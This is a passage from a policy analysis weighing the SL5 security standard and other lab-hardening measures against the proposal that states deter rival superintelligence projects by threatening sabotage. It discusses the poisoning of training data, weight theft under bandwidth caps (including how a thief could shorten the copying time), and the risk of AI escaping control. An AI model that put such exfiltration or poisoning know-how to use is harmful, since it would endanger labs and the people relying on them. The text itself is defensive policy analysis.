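The legal basis for sharing was also uncertain because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they exchange threat data, was close to expiring. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators had asked Congress to renew the act for ten years.

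Another proposal would bring the labs more fully into the existing system by designating AI a critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urges the government to do this and to put CISA in charge of protecting models and data centres. AI companies would gain access to federal security services and tools. The designation would also clarify their place in the AI-ISAC, which is uncertain because the AI-ISAC focuses on critical infrastructure.

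### What SL5 would involve

The most detailed public account of how to withstand attacks by a leading state comes from outside the government. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart co-leads, published a preliminary version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, so it began with what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

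The Plan tries to speed up data-centre construction by relaxing environmental permitting, but the Task Force warns that nobody can add these protections at short notice. A company that builds quickly now without planning for them may have to rebuild.

Under the SL5 standard, a lab develops, trains and uses its most valuable models on a network with no connection to the internet. That network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold only the systems that need direct access to the weights. Engineers cannot write and run code there interactively. They have to test and digitally sign every program before it goes in. The equipment sits in windowless, shielded rooms with no wireless devices, and nobody may be there alone.

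In 2024, RAND doubted that a lab could make its money from online customers and still reach SL5. The Task Force's main case avoids this problem because it assumes a lab whose AI has almost fully automated its research, making the models worth more for internal work than for sale. Such a lab could disconnect its best models, but it would need another system for anything it still sold to the public.

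The main barrier to stealing weights is a hardware cap on outgoing data, which each lab would set to suit the size of its models. At a limit of 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second, a thief using the whole link without interruption would need about 93 days to copy 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) of weights. Copying a 1-megabyte file of algorithmic secrets at the same rate would take 8 seconds.

The first result depends a good deal on the assumptions. A thief who stored each number less precisely, shrinking the file to a quarter of its size, would need only 23 days. One who used a tenth of the link to avoid attention would need about two and a half years for the full file. To make the 1-megabyte file of secrets take 93 days, the lab would have to cut the link to one bit per second, which would also keep almost all useful data from leaving.

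The limit also restricts the lab's own work. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 English words a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a mass-market service. The Task Force suggests saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. It concedes that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. (Guo and Tomlinson also mention limits of this kind, as an option for some high-security facilities, but propose no figure.)

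Sabotage is harder to prevent than the theft of weights, against which the Task Force proposes a physical barrier. The Task Force bases its building rules on those for US intelligence facilities, and which rules apply depends on whether a lab fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage and the theft of secrets. To guard against poisoned data, a lab would keep everything from outside in a physically separate area and screen it before use. But the Task Force admits that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker, so its defence against poisoning depends on research that may not succeed.

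Some of what is missing would have to come from the government. The Task Force is unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough against a foreign intelligence service, and thinks classified contracts or new legal powers may be necessary. The best encryption devices for links between sites are available only to the government and its contractors. The Plan's recommendation to work with developers could cover such help but does not mention it.

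RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) takes a narrower approach, presenting a design for SL5 facilities that only run already-trained models. Devices called data diodes let information pass in only one direction, and engineers use mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as intended. RAND believes operators could build such facilities today with proven technology.

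The facilities are feasible partly because they do much less than a lab. Their software is fixed, few people may enter, and connections to the outside are limited. Their stated aims are confidentiality and integrity, not keeping the service running under attack. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so it suits the military and intelligence data centres in the Plan. It would not protect a lab's training clusters, where researchers constantly change the software. The Task Force's target for those clusters is still 2028 or 2029, and in March 2026 commercial AI chips did not yet meet its requirements.

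## The case for leaving AI projects open to sabotage, and where hardening conflicts with it

The SL5 standard and the Action Plan's high-security data centres are both based on the assumption that America is safer if its AI projects are harder for foreign states to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) disputed this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published on 5 March, the day before Anthropic sent its requests to the White House. The regime they propose, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), works only if states can sabotage each other's most threatening projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data.

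### Why a rival would sabotage a bid for dominance

The three authors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state whose rival was about to build it would face two dangers. If the rival kept control of the AI, it might develop weapons that defeat a nuclear deterrent. If the rival lost control, the AI itself could threaten every country. The rival's promises would offer little reassurance. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney found it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant.

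The argument depends on one state pulling far ahead, because a small lead would give rivals little to fear. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether that would happen in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, estimating that China was only about six months behind the US. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a lead of months could become decisive during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. They said rivals would still have time to act, because most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence.

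Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a rival's options on an escalation ladder, from the quietest to the most violent:

1. espionage, to find out what the other side is building;
2. covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run;
3. overt cyberattacks on the data centre or the systems that support it;
4. physical attacks, including missile strikes;
5. wider hostilities, with threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

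The lower rungs of the escalation ladder give the target a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile. "Superintelligence Strategy" also calls for states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The threat of sabotage works only if the target can't block the attacks, so they want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. They compare this with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tightly limited their defences against nuclear missiles. A country that could block retaliation might risk striking first, so each side agreed to stay vulnerable if the other did.

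The comparison with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is imperfect because the treaty left cities exposed, but both powers kept protecting their missiles, in hardened silos and submarines, so that neither could win by attacking first. For this reason, Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses Cold War deterrence, since it relies on the threat of a first strike. Exposing a data centre keeps its owner cautious if the data centre is like a city, but tempts an enemy to attack in a crisis if it is more like a missile silo.

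Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM never depended on retaliation, so critics should not judge it by the standards of nuclear deterrence. This is a fair defence, but it removes much of the support the ABM Treaty seemed to provide, since the treaty's purpose was to keep retaliation possible.

### Security against terrorists but not superpowers

Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to keep their model weights from terrorists, whom states cannot reliably deter. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that labs vet their staff and receive threat intelligence from the government. Anthropic and OpenAI also requested threat intelligence that month. But *Superintelligence Strategy* calls security against a superpower "implausible".

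Hendrycks (2025), in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, granted that SL5 would have benefits but thought it far less crucial than SL3 or SL4, which he associated with insiders and non-state attackers. He was arguing against a government "AI Manhattan Project", but a private lab would face similar drawbacks. Strict vetting would drive away talent, because many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries and many others would not get a security clearance. The time and money a lab spent on keeping out a superpower would also set it back against competitors.

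Hendrycks's dividing line does not match RAND's. RAND designed SL4 to withstand the standard operations of intelligence agencies. A lab that reached SL4 to keep out terrorists would also block much state espionage, because the same defenses work against both.

This may suit MAIM better than *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests. To attack a lab at SL4, a state would have to mount one of its rare top-priority operations. It could not do that to every lab every month, but it might well do it to a project it thought would end its independence. However, RAND's levels measure resistance to theft, so we cannot infer from them how easily a state could still sabotage a lab at SL4.

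### What each measure would block

How much a hardening measure conflicts with MAIM depends on which rungs of the escalation ladder it blocks. The ratings below are rough inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | Espionage | Covert sabotage | Overt cyberattack | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence for labs | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Staff vetting | Partly | Partly | Little | No |
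| Bandwidth limits on weights | Theft of weights only | No | No | No |
| Integrity checks on training | No | Partly | Little | No |
| Buried data centres | Little | No | No | Partly |

Labs can use threat intelligence to learn which tricks to look for, and vetting removes some of the people a foreign service might recruit to spy on a project or sabotage it. A bandwidth limit keeps a spy from copying out the weights, but not from reporting how the research is going, which takes only a few sentences. Integrity checks can expose a corrupted model and help a lab restore a clean copy, though a sophisticated poisoning attack could still get past them.

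Burial is the only measure in the table that helps against missiles, but it doesn't stop a rival from bribing an engineer. A buried data centre also still needs power from the surface and must get rid of its heat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. No measure addresses the fifth rung, since a rival can always threaten something else.

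So a country that improves its security in the usual order blocks the quiet attacks first and leaves the violent ones. This alarms sympathisers of *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects could resist cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose SL5, so that a worried rival can see more and use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

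A rival that loses its covert options might also do nothing. Wildeford and Delaney point out that maiming attacks can themselves be deterred. In 2018 the first Trump administration said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. In that case hardening would take away the rival's covert options without pushing it towards open attack, and the United States would be better protected.

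### Can a lab stop theft and still allow sabotage?

The table suggests a compromise. A lab could cap the bandwidth out of its network to keep the weights from terrorists, but leave its power supply and buildings as they are so that a rival state could still sabotage the project.

The SL5 standard goes further than that, because it also aims to protect the integrity and availability of the project. A lab also cannot vet employees for the risk of theft without screening for sabotage, because someone who would sell the weights might equally corrupt them.

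Protecting the weights alone could make a rival keener on sabotage. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that stealing weights could also count as a maiming attack, because a stolen copy narrows the gap between the two states. Delaney notes that if the weaker state could still steal weights well into a recursion, it might never fall far enough behind to need to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about Russia for a similar reason. They think a country with a weak AI industry might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models.

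Relying on theft to reassure a rival would be a mistake, however. Delaney also observes that China's shortage of chips might keep it behind even with identical models. And the owner of the stolen model bears the loss whether or not the rival would have attacked.

### Whether protection could arrive in time

The SL5 Task Force is aiming to have the strongest protection ready in 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic thinks its systems could transform the work of large research teams from early 2027. If both dates are about right, the most dangerous period would begin before that protection was ready, and rivals could sabotage the leading projects whether or not anyone approved.

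If superpower-proof security is implausible, that supports the MAIM paper's claim that states are vulnerable now, but it also gives them little reason to promise not to build such security, as the paper proposes. An agreement is useful only if hardening might work, or if the attempt itself would frighten a rival.

The second possibility seems more serious. A state that saw its rival digging an enormous underground data centre would know it was losing its chance to attack, and it might strike during the years of construction. Most of SL5 would be less visible. Satellites can't photograph a bandwidth cap, for example, though a determined spy might learn of it.

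Unfinished defences also have some value, since a lab that stops ordinary state operations in 2027 is better off than one that stops nothing. RAND believes that operators could already build SL5 facilities for running finished models. In theory, such facilities conflict less with MAIM than fortified training clusters do. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) quotes the MAIM proposal's aim of sparing data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". The military data centres in the Action Plan would also mostly run models that others had trained.

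But a recursion consists largely of finished models at work. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. A facility secure enough for military secrets could also house those AIs. It may be clear to Washington whether the facility protects government computing or a bid for dominance, but a foreign government such as China's would have trouble telling from the outside.

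### Restraint that depends on seeing

MAIM requires each state to hold off attacking until its rival does something dangerous, so each has to know what the other is doing. Arnold, a political scientist, describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might fail to notice a powerful new model architecture in China and do nothing. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

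Hardening would make these mistakes more likely. Vetting, isolated networks and windowless rooms keep out spies who want to copy a model, but also those who would have reported that nothing alarming was going on. Arnold adds that a state can hardly distinguish the two kinds of spying, because knowledge of how far a rival has got overlaps with knowledge of how it got there. He expects both sides to respond with secrecy and counterespionage, whatever MAIM's supporters advise.

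"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests that AI systems could inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement, with an output as small as a single bit. This would work well with a hardened lab, because a one-bit answer would pass through the tightest bandwidth cap and reveal almost nothing about the lab's methods. A state could then block espionage and still let rivals verify its compliance.

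Nobody can rely on this yet because, as Arnold says, the tools do not exist. MAIM's proponents also think that a state could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this circular, because the state would have to threaten an attack for crossing a line that it could not monitor until the inspections began. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that precise lines are unnecessary and that states can clarify them through dialogue and early, mild sabotage. Hardening conflicts with this approach, because a hardened lab would be best at stopping mild sabotage.

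### How a rival would read the walls

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardens its AI project while dismissing demands for transparency and negotiation would confirm its hostile intentions. The Action Plan could give China some grounds to suspect that the United States wants to watch foreign projects while hiding its own, because the plan calls for data centres that can resist the most capable states and tells agencies to collect more intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

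Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy that would justify the suspicion, in which the United States would harden its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky but note that it would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory, which is what a rival would fear.

Yet protecting secrets is ordinary behaviour, and Arnold thinks Chinese labs are probably already harder to infiltrate than American ones. If secrecy alone proved that a state was seeking dominance, China would have been seeking it for some time. Hendrycks and Khoja's test also covers only a state that both shields its projects and refuses to talk.

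Mazarr would combine hardening with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse, conceal and strengthen its own so that it did not have to trust the promise completely. A state that expected its AI industry to survive an attack would have less reason to panic or strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict, and do not present it as a way to win the race.

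Mazarr's plan has its own tension, because it would hide parts of the American system while learning as much as possible about the Chinese one. It also relies on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without a moment when one state can dominate. If he is right, a rival can tolerate a well-defended leader, but if recursive AI development can turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, the same defences would protect a state attempting it. He reports that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, so they do not seem to be thinking in MAIM's terms.

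### What vulnerability would buy

Staying open to attack is worthwhile only if the threat of attack changes what the leading state does. Abecassis doubts it would. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from an earlier version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller add that, without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other.

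Sabotage that only delays a lab could still matter. If Thiergart is right, a lab that loses a few weeks during a recursion may never catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja also see value in making a rival spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research. But the threat of sabotage then encourages the hardening that *Superintelligence Strategy* asks states to forgo, and a state under that threat would need a strong reason to leave itself exposed.

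Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose its power if the United States controlled superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and a different view of China's leaders would change them substantially.

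Taken at face value, these figures mean that the benefit of staying vulnerable, in the cases where MAIM worked, would have to be at least four times the harm, to make up for the cases where it did not. The true multiple is higher, because some means of sabotage would remain after hardening, and MAIM would still work in some of that 25 percent of cases. A benefit of that size is conceivable if the alternative is a war or an AI that nobody controls. But the harm to a lab would start at once, because a rival's spies could use the same routes that the rival might save for sabotage in a crisis.
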